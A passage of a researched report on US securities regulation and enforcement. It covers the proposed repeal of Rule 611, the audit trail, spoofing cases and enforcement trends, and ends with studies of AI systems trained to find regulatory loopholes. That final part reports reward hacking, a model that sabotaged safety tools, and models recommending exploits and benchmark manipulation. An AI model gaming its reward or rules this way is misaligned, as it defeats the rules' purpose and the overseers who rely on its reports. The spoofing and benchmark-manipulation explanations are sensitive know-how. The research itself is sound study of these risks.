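*SEC's Bid to End Order Protection Rule Stirs Industry Debate* (Schmerken, 2026) reports that many of those who wrote to the SEC agreed that Rule 611 had disappointed. Supporters of rescinding the rule could also cite SEC chairman Paul Atkins, who as a commissioner in 2005 voted against Regulation NMS, as did Cynthia Glassman. The American Securities Association's *ASA Submits Comments on SEC Proposal to Rescind Rule 611* says that 20 years of evidence has confirmed Atkins's dissent.

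Some of the strongest requests for more detail came from supporters. The securities industry association SIFMA (2026) agreed that the SEC should reduce complexity, but warned that other rules depended on Rules 611 and 610(e). It wants the SEC and FINRA to publish a framework for best execution before the repeal takes effect. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) also reported a call for clear guidance on how much discretion brokers would have. The principle could therefore harden into detailed rules, as Black described, before brokers begin to rely on it alone.

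The law firm Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026) questioned whether rescinding Rule 611 would save money. The SEC says exchanges are now so well connected that the rule is unnecessary, but the rule helped create those connections. Brokers that disconnect from small exchanges may have to pay other brokers for access when best execution requires trading there. Skadden's *A New Era for Equity Market Structure* (2026) expected trading venues to gain flexibility and smaller exchanges to face more pressure.

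Citadel Securities warned that investors could pay for the change. Finance Magnates' *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule* also described a compromise that would keep Rule 611 for larger venues and let brokers ignore the prices of smaller ones. Brokers would have to connect to fewer venues, but an exchange near the cutoff would have a strong reason to increase its volume.

The SEC estimated that firms would save between $22.8 million and $45.6 million a year on maintaining their systems, after a one-time cost of $40.9 million. These savings are small compared with the possible effect on prices. If investors traded 10 billion shares a day, an average loss of less than two-thousandths of a cent per share would cancel even the higher figure, and a gain of the same size would double it. The case for rescission therefore depends mainly on whether brokers would make better decisions without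 the rule, which is much harder to estimate than the cost of software.

The proposal is still pending, and Gayed reported that Rule 611 would likely end in early 2027. The SEC is reviewing the options market separately, and a similar ban on trade-throughs would remain there.

### More exact rules for order types

Rules on order types have become more detailed rather than giving way to principles. Examples are the fuller descriptions that followed the Direct Edge case and IEX's published formula. NYSE Arca dropped some order types, but it did not replace the remaining descriptions with a general duty to rank orders fairly.

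If the SEC rescinds Rule 611 and the locking ban, exchanges could delete some of this text but might also have to add some. Federal rules would no longer define an intermarket sweep order, for example, and the SEC acknowledges that exchanges would need to write their own definitions or drop the term. Sidley asks whether one exchange could display a locked market in its own book if both orders were post-only. An exchange would need an exact answer before programming its matching engine.

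Detailed rules can also become more flexible. In 2005 the SEC said that "immediate" access to a price excluded any deliberate delay, but in 2016 it relaxed that reading, which helped IEX. The rule still uses the word "immediate", but applying it now requires a judgment about purpose. Black cites the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's observation that officials tend to make strict rules more flexible and vague principles more precise.

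### The direction by market and subject

| Market and subject | What changed | Direction by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US futures, risks of electronic trading | The CFTC dropped a detailed proposal and adopted three principles | Remained with principles |
| EU, algorithmic trading | MiFID II added technical standards, and later reviews kept them | More detail |
| US stocks, order types | Exchanges wrote fuller descriptions and formulas | More detail |
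| US stocks, choice of venue | The SEC proposed to rely on best execution without Rule 611 | Less detail if adopted |

Written rules have not generally given way to principles. The United States has moved toward principles in some cases and toward detailed rules in others, even within its stock market. The EU has kept far more detailed rules on algorithmic trading than the CFTC wanted for its own markets.

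Kaplow's comparison explains part of the pattern. A matching engine ranks millions of orders a day, so someone has to decide in advance how it will treat each one. If the rulebook leaves this out, the software still contains the decision, but only the exchange and some of its customers know about it. Regulators examine an exchange's risk controls much less often than an engine ranks orders, and the right controls vary from one exchange to another, so a principle is more practical for risk controls.

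Rule 611 fits the theory poorly, because computers apply it cheaply to a huge number of trades. The SEC argues that the rule now does more harm than good, even if it is easy to apply. Without it, brokers' computers would still need exact instructions about where to send each order. Each broker would write its own, and most customers would never see them.

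## Whether enforcement kept up

A ban on spoofing or a broker's duty of best execution won't restrain a trader who expects to get away with ignoring it. To enforce either rule, a regulator must notice the conduct, trace it to a person or firm, prove that it broke the rule, and impose a penalty large enough to deter violations. Suppose regulators notice half of all violations, trace 80% of those, and prove 75% of the ones they trace. A violator then has a 30% chance of paying anything, so the total amount owed must exceed about 3.3 times the gain for breaking the rule to lose money on average.

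### Seeing and tracing the orders

The flash crash of May 2010 showed how little of the market US regulators could see. The public data feed gave the best bid and offer on each exchange, but it left out orders at worse prices, as Flanagan (2014) explained in *SEC Has MIDAS Touch*. When prices fell through several levels within seconds, the feed couldn't show which orders had been waiting at those levels or when traders had canceled them.

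As a quick remedy, the SEC bought the Market Information Data Analytics System (MIDAS), which uses software that Tradeworx built for high-frequency trading. MIDAS was running within a year of the SEC's announcement, according to FinTech Futures' *SEC hopes for Midas touch from HFT surveillance system*. The SEC's *MIDAS* reports that the system collects about a billion records a day, each time-stamped in microseconds, from the direct feeds of 13 stock exchanges. The records cover displayed orders, changes, cancellations and trades, including off-exchange trades.

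These are largely the same feeds that fast traders buy, and they do not show who sent an order. An investigator might see 5,000 offers appear and vanish within a second without knowing whether they came from one firm or fifty. The feeds also omit hidden orders until they trade.

The SEC meant the Consolidated Audit Trail to fill these gaps. It tracks each order in US stocks and options from the broker that first receives it, through every change and transfer to another venue, until the order is executed or cancelled. It also attaches a customer code to each order, so investigators can link orders that one person sends through several brokers. Such a code would have connected Suyun Gu's two brokerage accounts, at least until he began trading in other people's names. It would have been less help against Behruz Afshar, who lied to his broker about who owned the second account.

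In July 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the audit trail, and in November 2016 it approved their joint plan. The exchanges and FINRA replaced their first contractor in 2019. Brokers began reporting in June 2020, ten years after the crash, and had to supply customer information from July 2022. MIDAS took far less time because the SEC could buy existing data and run the system alone. The audit trail required competing exchanges to agree on the design and cost of a database that would monitor them and their best customers.

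The finished database still can't show which of two brokers reacted first when their reactions were very close together. The 2016 plan let brokers' clocks be wrong by up to 50 milliseconds, more than 1,000 times the median winning margin of 46 microseconds in the London races that Aquilina and colleagues studied. A single exchange's records can show the order because one clock stamps every message.

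### Who pays for the audit trail

The main threat to the audit trail has been a dispute over money. InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* reported that the trail's projected annual cost had passed $248 million, before several rounds of cuts brought the 2025 forecast down to about $196 million. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said the costs had "ballooned beyond belief". The exchanges proposed saving money partly by leaving out options market makers' quotes, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC's 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). Snipers in the options market trade against those quotes.

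In July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit struck down the SEC's 2023 plan for sharing the database's cost but left the database running. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers. Under the SEC's temporary replacement, the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third of the charge on a trade.

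Citadel Securities also asked the SEC to stop the operators from spending money they had collected under the old plan. In February, Corso's *SEC Rejects Call To Halt Consolidated Audit Trail Spending* (2026) reported that the SEC had declined to do so immediately. By May 2026, Citadel and the American Securities Association were back before the Eleventh Circuit, challenging another SEC order. SIFMA, the main securities industry association, supported them and asked for a stay in its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, also filed a brief supporting them.

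In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the audit trail. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), 29 exchanges and associations would give up joint control, and they and the brokers would report directly to the SEC. Congress would fund the system through the federal budget. The public can comment until January 25, 2027. The change would end the dispute between exchanges and brokers over the system's cost, but Congress could shrink the database in any year by cutting its budget.

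### Haim Bodek's tip

Even complete order data are of limited use to an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. In the Hide Not Slide example, an outsider would have seen only two bids displayed at $8.00 and a seller trading with one of them. To recognize a problem, an investigator would have needed to know that the other buyer had arrived first and that the exchange's approved rules didn't explain the ranking.

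Haim Bodek ran Trading Machines, whose stock trading began losing money in 2009. Bodek, a Direct Edge customer, has said that he found out why from an employee there, who told him about Hide Not Slide and suggested that he use it. In 2011 he took his complaint about order types to the SEC. After the exchanges settled in January 2015, his lawyers publicly identified him as the whistleblower.

Bodek's importance to the case is hard to measure because the SEC keeps its informants' identities confidential and its settlement order does not mention a tip. Direct Edge began sending draft corrections of its rules to SEC staff in July 2011, so the staff might have discovered the problem without him. But neither MIDAS nor the audit trail existed then, and Bodek could explain what the order type did and how the exchange had sold it. UBS, by contrast, withdrew PrimaryPegPlus after questions from SEC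 examiners.

The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, gave people like Bodek a reason to come forward. An informant whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. On a $14 million penalty that would be between $1.4 million and $4.2 million. The SEC awarded $255 million in the fiscal year 2024, $60 million in 2025 and more than $158 million in 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). (The government's fiscal year ends on September 30.)

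The equivalent program at the CFTC has awarded about $390 million since 2014, in cases that produced nearly $3.2 billion in sanctions, but its funding is less secure. The CFTC Office of Inspector General's *Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) warned that a separate account for the program's running costs had expired in September 2025. The program's office now pays those costs from the same fund as the awards. If a few large awards empty the fund, the office will have to close until new penalties refill it.

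### Proving an intent to cancel

Spoofing is harder to prove than to see because a violation depends on the trader's intent. Dodd-Frank banned spoofing in futures markets by name, and the ban took effect in July 2011. A few weeks later Michael Coscia, who ran a small New Jersey firm, Panther Energy Trading, began using two spoofing programs.

Suppose the best bid for a futures contract is $99 and the best offer is $101. A spoofing program places a small order to buy at $99, then large orders to sell at $100.90, $100.80 and $100.70. Other traders see the sudden supply, expect the price to fall, and sell to the program at $99. The program then cancels its large orders and does the reverse, placing large orders to buy until someone pays $101 for the contract it just bought. Coscia's programs could complete this cycle in less than a second.

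The large orders were real, and anyone quick enough could have traded with them. The cancellations alone proved little. Prosecutors needed evidence of what Coscia wanted when he placed the orders, and they found much of it in the software. The appeals court opinion by Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, describes three conditions under which the programs canceled the large orders:

- A set fraction of a second had passed.
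- Another trader had begun to fill one of the large orders.
- The small order on the other side had traded in full.

Coscia's program withdrew the rest of a large order when part of it traded. This was especially damaging to him, because a trader who wanted to sell 500 contracts would be pleased when someone bought the first ten. The programmer also testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". Order data from the Chicago Mercantile Exchange fitted this account, since 35.61% of Coscia's small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of the large ones.

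A jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and fraud in November 2015, in the first criminal trial under the new ban. The judge sentenced him to 36 months in prison (*United States v. Coscia*, 7th Cir. 2017).

On appeal, Coscia argued that the ban was too vague for a trader to know which canceled orders were illegal. The Seventh Circuit rejected this argument in August 2017. Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge* explains that the intent requirement was decisive. A fill-or-kill order, for example, cancels itself if it cannot trade in full at once, but its sender hopes it will trade, while a spoofer hopes the order will not. The Justice Department opposed a further appeal in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2018), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

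The NASD's test of "excessive" trading was vague. The spoofing ban contains no number either, but it depends on traders' intentions, which they know, so they don't have to guess what a regulator will consider too much. They also can't stay just below a limit, as Afshar's friends hoped to do with the limit of 390 orders a day. But this wording requires prosecutors to prove a state of mind. Coscia had set out his intentions in written conditions and explained them to a programmer. A program that learned by trial and error to cancel its large orders would leave the same order data but no such instructions.

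Prosecutors later pursued traders at much larger firms, and in 2020 JPMorgan reached one of the biggest spoofing settlements. Three of its former traders argued that their canceled orders had not misrepresented an essential part of any bargain and so could not be fraud. The Seventh Circuit disagreed in August 2025, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*. Prosecutors can therefore still use the general fraud laws as well as the specific ban. They were still bringing such cases in June 2026, when *Hedge fund founder faces five years in prison* (Appel, 2026) reported on another.

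### Checking orders before they reach an exchange

Coscia used his programs for about ten weeks in 2011. The CFTC settled with him 21 months after he stopped, and his first appeal ended four years after that. A regulator that wants to stop a program within seconds has to have orders checked before they reach the exchange.

The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010, makes brokers responsible for checking orders before they reach an exchange. Some brokers had been letting fast trading firms send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name. Under the rule, a broker's systems must reject any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that looks like a mistake because of its price, size or similarity to earlier orders. The broker must control these checks directly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

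Knight Capital, one of the largest brokers for retail orders, showed that a limit does little if no software enforces it. When Knight was installing new code for a New York Stock Exchange program in the summer of 2012, a technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers. That server still held a function Knight no longer used, and on August 1 a setting in the new orders switched it on. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had moved the code that counted the shares years earlier, so the function kept sending orders.

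In about 45 minutes, the server turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million. One account that received the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight's systems did not compare that limit with outgoing orders. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not set up those messages as alerts.

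In October 2013 Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the Market Access Rule. The SEC had to prove only that the firm's controls were inadequate, not that anyone at Knight intended harm, which made this case much simpler than Coscia's. But the rule had been in force for about a year when Knight failed, and the SEC examined the missing check only after the loss exposed it.

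The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight lost on the trades, so it can't have given the firm much more reason to be careful. A firm with a profitable exploit has no such losses to fear, and its orders usually look normal. Gu's trades of 500 cheap options at a time would not have triggered a check designed to catch huge or mispriced orders.

### Penalties compared with gains

Whether a penalty deters someone depends on how much they gain by breaking the rule and how likely they are to be penalized. The gain and the penalty are both public in a few cases, including Coscia's. He made about $1.4 million. The CFTC ordered him and his firm to hand this over and pay another $1.4 million (CFTC, 2013), and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined him about $900,000, according to JD Supra's *High Frequency Trader "Spoofs" And "Layers" His Way To Penalties*. The total bill was $3.7 million, so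 he could have expected to make money from spoofing if he thought his chance of getting caught was below 38%.

The same calculation for three cases from earlier sections, leaving out interest and legal costs, gives these results:

| Case | Gain | Penalty beyond returning the gain | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup's bond trades, 2004 | £9.96 million | £4 million | Above 71% |
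| Gu's trades with himself | $621,000 | $621,000 | Above 50% |
| Coscia's spoofing | $1.4 million | About $2.3 million | Above 38% |
| Afshar's alternating accounts | Over $2.2 million | None, since the group paid about $1.9 million in total | Money alone would not deter |

At the opening example's 30% chance of detection, all four would have come out ahead on average. Nobody knows the real chance, which could be higher for a clumsy scheme like Gu's and much lower for a subtle one.

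Penalties other than money can matter more to the people involved. Coscia went to prison, and the SEC barred Behruz Afshar and his broker from the industry. One CFTC commissioner thought Coscia's first settlement was too mild because it kept him out of the market for only a year, and wanted a much longer ban to deter others (Chilton, 2013, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton*). Such penalties depend on finding a responsible individual, which is easier at a firm run by one man than at a bank where five people share the design of a program.

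For the order types, the penalties cannot be compared with the gains. The SEC did not publish what Direct Edge earned from Hide Not Slide, so its $14 million penalty could have been several times the gain or a small part of it. UBS's settlement covered several failings, and the public record does not show what PrimaryPegPlus alone was worth to the bank. The high-frequency firms that asked for Hide Not Slide paid nothing, because the exchange was responsible for describing it accurately.

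### Cases and staff in 2025 and 2026

US regulators have recently brought far fewer cases of all kinds. The SEC figures come from WilmerHale's comparison, and the CFTC staff numbers come from the agency's inspector general.

| Fiscal year | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC enforcement actions | 583 | 456 | 348 |
| Money the SEC obtained in orders | $8.2 billion | $17.9 billion | $1.1 billion |
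| Money the SEC returned to investors | $345 million | $262 million | $731 million |
| CFTC staff at year end | About 708 | About 556 | |

The SEC's caseload fell by 40% in two years. Its 2025 caseload was already the lowest in at least 20 years, according to Sidley's *SEC Enforcement FY2025 Results Signal Shift in Priorities* (2026). The amount of money obtained that year is misleading, because most of it came from the final judgment in a fraud case the SEC brought in 2009. Excluding that case, the SEC obtained $2.7 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Enforcement Activity Drops Dramatically as Agency 'Resets'* (2026).

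Of the 348 actions in 2026, 113 followed automatically from earlier convictions or court orders, and 235 were new. The consulting firm Brattle Group counted 92 new actions in the first half of the year (*First Half of FY26 SEC Enforcement Activity*, 2026). If Brattle and the SEC counted the same way, the pace rose in the second half.

The decline at the CFTC was steeper. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren cited a count of 58 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2024 and 11 in the twelve months after the change of administration in January 2025. NPR calculated in *As crypto and prediction markets expand, their regulator shrinks* (2026) that the agency brought nearly 80% fewer actions in 2025 than its annual average over the previous ten years.

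The Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Program Inspection Report* (2026) listed 530 full-time employees at the CFTC. The agency told NPR that it expected to hire about 100 people by the end of 2026. The administration requested money for 650 employees in the following fiscal year, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFTC's Ex-Leaders Doubt It Can Juggle Crypto, Prediction Markets*. That would still leave the agency smaller than it was in 2024, while Congress is considering making it responsible for much of the cryptocurrency market.

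The CFTC and the SEC both still list market manipulation among their priorities. David Miller, who became the CFTC's enforcement director in March 2026, named spoofing and wash trading in his first speech, though he also said that "the era of regulation by enforcement is over" (Paul Hastings' *CFTC's New Director of Enforcement Discusses Priorities*). The SEC has created an office that uses AI to search for suspicious trading, and WilmerHale expects it to find anomalies earlier and request documents more often. The SEC (2026) also reported hiring lawyers, accountants, technologists and data specialists during the year.

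### Fewer violations or less effort

Better compliance is unlikely to explain much of the recent fall in cases, because the fall happened too quickly. Coscia's prison sentence may have frightened other spoofers, and exchanges have described their order types more carefully since 2015, but enforcement cases usually concern conduct from years before. The SEC's 2015 case against Direct Edge, for example, began with an order type from 2009. A sudden improvement in behavior in 2025 would therefore show up mainly in the case numbers of later years.

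The decline also coincided with a change of leadership at the SEC. The legal site Mondaq counted 192 SEC actions in the eight months of the 2025 fiscal year that followed January 20, which leaves 264 for the first four. Insurance Journal put the share from those first four months lower, at nearly half the total, but by either count the monthly pace then fell by about half or more. It fell partly because the outgoing leadership had hurried to file cases before the inauguration.

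The agencies do not attribute the change to better behavior either. The SEC said it had deliberately "recentered" its program, and Atkins has argued that the number of cases is not the best measure of success. The CFTC decided in 2025 to send only material compliance violations to its enforcement lawyers (Paul, Weiss' *CFTC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*). That September it settled with ten firms at once for a total of $8.3 million, completing what its acting chair had called an "enforcement sprint" (Sidley's *The CFTC's Completion of "Enforcement Sprint" Offers Insight*).

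Former CFTC lawyers told NPR that the agency had also dropped cases it had already started. Joe Konizeski, who worked there for 26 years and was among those forced out in 2025, said the acting chair had ordered all cryptocurrency cases closed, and that the agency also dropped a currency fraud case because it was short of staff. The CFTC did not directly answer claims that it had punished staff for bringing cryptocurrency cases, and said many employees had chosen to leave.

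A shortage of commissioners is another possible cause, since the CFTC had only two for part of 2025 and one by December. But the law firm Foley & Lardner notes that the agency brought many cases in late 2021 and early 2022, when it also had only two. That makes staff cuts and policy more likely explanations, though it doesn't distinguish between them.

An agency can reduce its overall effort without reducing its effort against automated exploits. For example, it could drop hundreds of cases about late filings and poor record-keeping while pursuing every spoofer it found, and the totals combine all of these cases. About two-thirds of the SEC's new cases in both 2025 and 2026 charged at least one individual, so it has not turned to easy settlements with companies.

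A better test would count suspicious patterns in the order data, because the case totals that the two agencies report cannot show whether enforcement kept up. Suppose the audit trail showed 40 spoofing-like patterns per million orders in 2024 and 20 in 2026. If cases also halved, that would be consistent with better compliance. If the patterns had stayed at 40, the same drop in cases would point to less enforcement. The SEC already has this kind of data, and Aquilina and colleagues showed by counting races that researchers can measure brief events across a whole market.

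Congress's audit agency, the GAO, has agreed to review the CFTC's staff cuts. Warren asked it to find out whether the cuts contributed to the fall in enforcement. NPR reported that the GAO planned to begin the review in December 2026.

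## Experiments with AI systems that find loopholes

People spotted most of the gaps described so far. Suyun Gu heard a broker's chief executive talk about free options trading, Michael Coscia told a programmer what he wanted, and a trading firm asked Direct Edge for a better place in the queue. Researchers have since tested whether AI systems can find such gaps when told little more than to earn a high score.

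Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Its designers want a certain result, but they can reward only what the score measures. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a model that earns points when its code passes a set of tests may learn to produce the expected answers without solving the problem. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* covers a November 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic that used coding tasks from the development of its own model, Claude. The experimental model went on to sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do that.

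In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) point out that regulations, like these scores, set measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions but leave part of their purpose unstated. They built 72 simulated rule systems to test whether a model trained to score well under a regulation would learn to defeat the regulation's purpose.

### Real rules without their amendments

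For 32 of the 72 systems, the researchers took a real regulation that officials had later amended to close loopholes, and removed those amendments. The subjects include drug patents, airline tickets, the National Basketball Association's salary cap and an SEC rule on trading by company insiders. If the model proposed something that a removed amendment would have stopped, it had found a loophole that the rule-maker thought worth closing.

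Another 20 systems contain loopholes that the researchers planted. The last 20 place the same loopholes in invented worlds, such as a magical academy, where knowledge of real institutions helps less.

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model reads the rule, the scoring system and any patches added so far, then writes six plans in ordinary prose.
2. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates each plan into actions from a list that the first model cannot see. It then works out the consequences and calculates a score.
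3. A plan that breaks a patch earns no reward. Any other plan earns half a point, or a full point if it beats the best score so far, plus up to one more point for its rank among the six.
4. Training makes the better-rewarded plans more likely, and a new patch closes each successful exploit.

Ten rounds produce 60 plans for each rule. The model is never told to look for loopholes, but the reward encourages it to, because it gets extra reward for beating the previous best score while the list of prohibited methods grows.

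On average, the trained model's plans matched 61.25% of the missing amendments (its recall). About nine in ten of the strategies it found matched a real amendment (a precision of 90.85%). Liu and colleagues compared these results with three methods that used the same number of plans but did not train the model.

| Method | Recall, real rules | Precision, real rules | Recall, planted loopholes | Recall, invented worlds |
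|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| 60 plans at once, without feedback | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompts with the latest patches | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Combining and altering the best plans | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

The untrained model found more than half of the real loopholes by writing 60 plans, so training added only 7.5 percentage points. It may have read about some of these loopholes, since the rules and their amendments are public. In the invented worlds, the untrained model did better than the trained one. Training on the real rules did seem to teach something more general, because the best version trained that way beat direct training on both sets of planted loopholes by over 15 points.

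### An airline ticket and a drug patent

In the airline example, the score rewards a traveler for reaching a destination cheaply. Sometimes a flight to Chicago costs more than a flight to Denver that stops in Chicago, so a traveler can buy the Denver ticket and leave the airport in Chicago. Airlines prohibit this practice, known as hidden-city ticketing. The model recommended it, along with taking only carry-on luggage, since a checked bag would go on to Denver. It also advised against adding a frequent-flyer number to the booking, because the airline could confiscate the miles.

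That single plan matched nine of the ten missing amendments. At least one match looks generous, because the plan called for travelers to compare fuel surcharges, as any careful shopper might, and was credited with exploiting a gap in how airlines audit those surcharges. According to the study, its automated judge may give too much credit to broad strategies.

In the drug patent example, the patches followed the order of real reforms. The first stopped drug companies from using repeated 30-month stays to delay cheaper generics, as Congress did in 2003. The next ones limited payments to generic manufacturers for staying out of the market. The Supreme Court opened such payments to antitrust challenges in 2013. Later patches resembled bills that Congress had not passed by 2026. The model may have found the most profitable loopholes first, as drug companies presumably did, or it may have learned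 the history from its training data. The researchers describe the match as a tendency that won't hold in every case.

### Larger penalties and a hundred rounds of patches

Liu and colleagues raised the penalties in the scoring system to as much as 20 times their original size. In a social media example, the penalty for a suspended account would rise from 100 points to 2,000. The model took longer to find its first loophole, but its overall recall hardly changed. A penalty matters only if the plan is likely to incur it, and a plan that complies with the text of the rules may never incur one.

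Changes to the training method did not help much either. On three of the real rules, the model originally found 70% of the missing amendments. Making its choice of words less random was the most effective change, and it reduced this to 57%.

The model's own judgment was an unreliable safeguard. It often refused when the researchers asked it to "hack this system", but it almost never refused when they asked for a high score, even though its plans then used loopholes. When it reviewed the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% as exploitative. It was better at recognizing exploits that used explicit legal or ethical language than those that relied on unclear procedures.

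For five of the real rules, the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100. They counted 219 different loopholes in total, from 12 under the basketball salary cap to 65 for airline tickets. Scores peaked by round 12 for three of the rules and by round 50 for all five, but new loopholes continued to appear. Many later plans reused an old exploit, reworded to fit the latest patches.

The study attributes this to patches that banned a visible sign of the exploit without removing what made it profitable. The NASD made a similar mistake in 1988 when it counted a purchase and sale as a day trade only if both went through SOES.

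The patches reduced what the model could gain. Scores fell after their peaks, and in the last round the pass rate was zero for four of the five rules, which suggests the accumulated patches had become very hard to satisfy. But the simulated rule-maker had an advantage over any real one, because it saw every successful exploit and closed it before the next round. The SEC, by contrast, first saw draft corrections to the Hide Not Slide rules more than three years before it approved new ones.

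Gemini scored the plans and decided which amendments they matched. Human reviewers agreed with 93 of 100 matching decisions and accepted about 90% of its translations of plans into actions. In a separate test, the model being trained correctly predicted which of two plans Gemini would score higher 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance, so it was probably not succeeding just by learning Gemini's preferences.

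The main experiment trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Four other open models found 46% to 52% of the missing amendments. The study did not test the leading closed models, and it cannot show that any of the plans would have worked against a real airline or drug regulator.

### Firms just inside the line

Real rule-makers deal with many firms that learn from one another. In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, Xufeng He (2026) simulated markets of 80 firms to study what happens when a regulator makes a rule machine-readable, so that computers can apply it directly. Each firm chose among seven strategies, from doing more than the rule required to openly breaking it. The firms learned from their own profits and copied profitable competitors.

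In this model, the law limits how risky a firm's conduct can be. The limit starts at 0.58 on an invented scale. A firm counts as just inside the limit if its risk is no more than 0.045 below it, which at first means between 0.535 and 0.58. The simulation compared five regulatory regimes and ran each 30 times.

| Regime | Firms just inside the line | Consumer harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous rule, never updated | 36.7% | 0.175 |
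| Machine-readable rule, never updated | 41.1% | 0.202 |
| Machine-readable rule, updated in response to harm or crowding at the line | 40.9% | 0.194 |
| Machine-readable rule, updated by a program that learns | 38.2% | 0.183 |
| Machine-readable rule with updates, random audits and outcome checks | 38.0% | 0.177 |

Making the rule machine-readable raised the share of firms just inside the limit by 4.4 percentage points. A regulator would have seen a much larger increase, from 28.1% to 40.3%, because a clearer rule also makes firms' positions easier to measure. Regulators could look for similar crowding at real limits, such as the threshold of 390 options orders a day, but they would need to separate changes in firms' behavior from changes in measurement.

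Ordinary updating reduced harm slightly but had no clear effect on crowding at the limit. Under one of the riskier strategies, a firm aims for 0.008 below the limit, which means 0.572 when the limit is 0.58 and 0.542 if the regulator lowers it to 0.55. The firm is a little more careful under the lower limit but still does as little as the rule allows.

An outcome check looks for harm to consumers, so a harmful firm cannot protect itself by barely complying with the written rule. In a smaller set of runs, removing the outcome check raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the random element in the audits raised it only to 0.179. Nearly all the improvement came from the outcome check, even though its information about harm was imprecise and partly delayed. The regulator still needs some measure of harm, and the SEC's findings on Hide Not Slide contain no estimate of what other traders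 lost.

Even with these checks, harm was no lower than under the ambiguous rule. Xufeng He chose the costs, harms and learning speeds instead of estimating them from data, so the figures don't describe any real industry. One assumption is that firms adjust faster and copy one another more when a rule is machine-readable. With more precise measurement alone, 37.6% of firms were just inside the line, compared with 41.3% with all the assumed effects.

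The simulated firms were also unusually willing to break the law. Under the machine-readable rule without updates, nearly half chose to violate it openly even when penalties were high. On an exchange, by contrast, the matching engine can reject many illegal orders.

### Simulated lawsuits

A lawsuit gives each side many chances to impose costs on the other while following the rules of procedure. In *LegalSim*, Badhe (2025) simulated lawsuits between two programs. The programs could choose from 13 moves, such as requesting documents, filing motions or offering to settle. A simulated judge, either permissive or strict, decided whether to grant motions and punish abuse.

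Badhe used an exploit score to compare four ways of choosing moves. The score rose when a party increased its opponent's costs and workload or pressed for a settlement despite having a weak case.

| How the program chose its moves | Win rate, counting settlements as half a win | Exploit score, permissive judge | Exploit score, strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 74.2% | 1.01 | 1.12 |
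| Learned choice of tactic, with GPT-4o choosing the move | 57.1% | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o alone | 43.3% | 10.92 | 10.38 |
| Handwritten rules | 25.4% | 23.24 | 25.09 |

In one typical sequence, a party made repeated document requests, each moderate enough to avoid punishment, and offered to settle between requests. Each step was permitted, but together the steps raised the other side's costs.

The two untrained programs had the highest exploit scores and the lowest win rates. Abusive tactics therefore do not require reinforcement learning, and they won few cases here. The trained program had practiced only against the handwritten rules, and it had an advantage only over those rules in direct matches.

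The reward directly encouraged the abusive sequences that Badhe calls "emergent". The trained program gained 0.20 points for each unit of extra burden on its opponent and lost only 0.01 for each unit of its own costs. The study's figures also do not support its conclusion that stricter sanctions reduced exploitation. The average exploit score was 24.6 when the judge was least likely to impose sanctions and 25.7 when most likely. Badhe did not compare the simulated lawsuits with real court cases.

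### Learning to move a benchmark

The law professor Gabriel Rauterberg and several colleagues ran an experiment closer to the trading cases. They simulated a stock market with an order book and trained a program to trade in it. The program also held a contract whose value depended on a benchmark, the volume-weighted average price of trades. *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (Rauterberg 2025) reports that contracts worth trillions of dollars depend on benchmarks calculated from real trades.

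A contract to sell shares at the day's average price can make a losing trade worthwhile. For example, a program has agreed to sell 100,000 shares at that average. Other traders exchange 10,000 shares at $10.00, and the program buys another 10,000 at $10.10, which raises the average to $10.05. After the benchmark period ends, it sells those 10,000 shares for $10.00 each. It loses $1,000 on them but receives $5,000 more under the contract than it would have at an average of $10.00.

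| Part of the strategy | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Buying and reselling shares | 10,000 × ($10.00 − $10.10) | −$1,000 |
| Higher price under the contract | 100,000 × ($10.05 − $10.00) | +$5,000 |
| Total | | +$4,000 |

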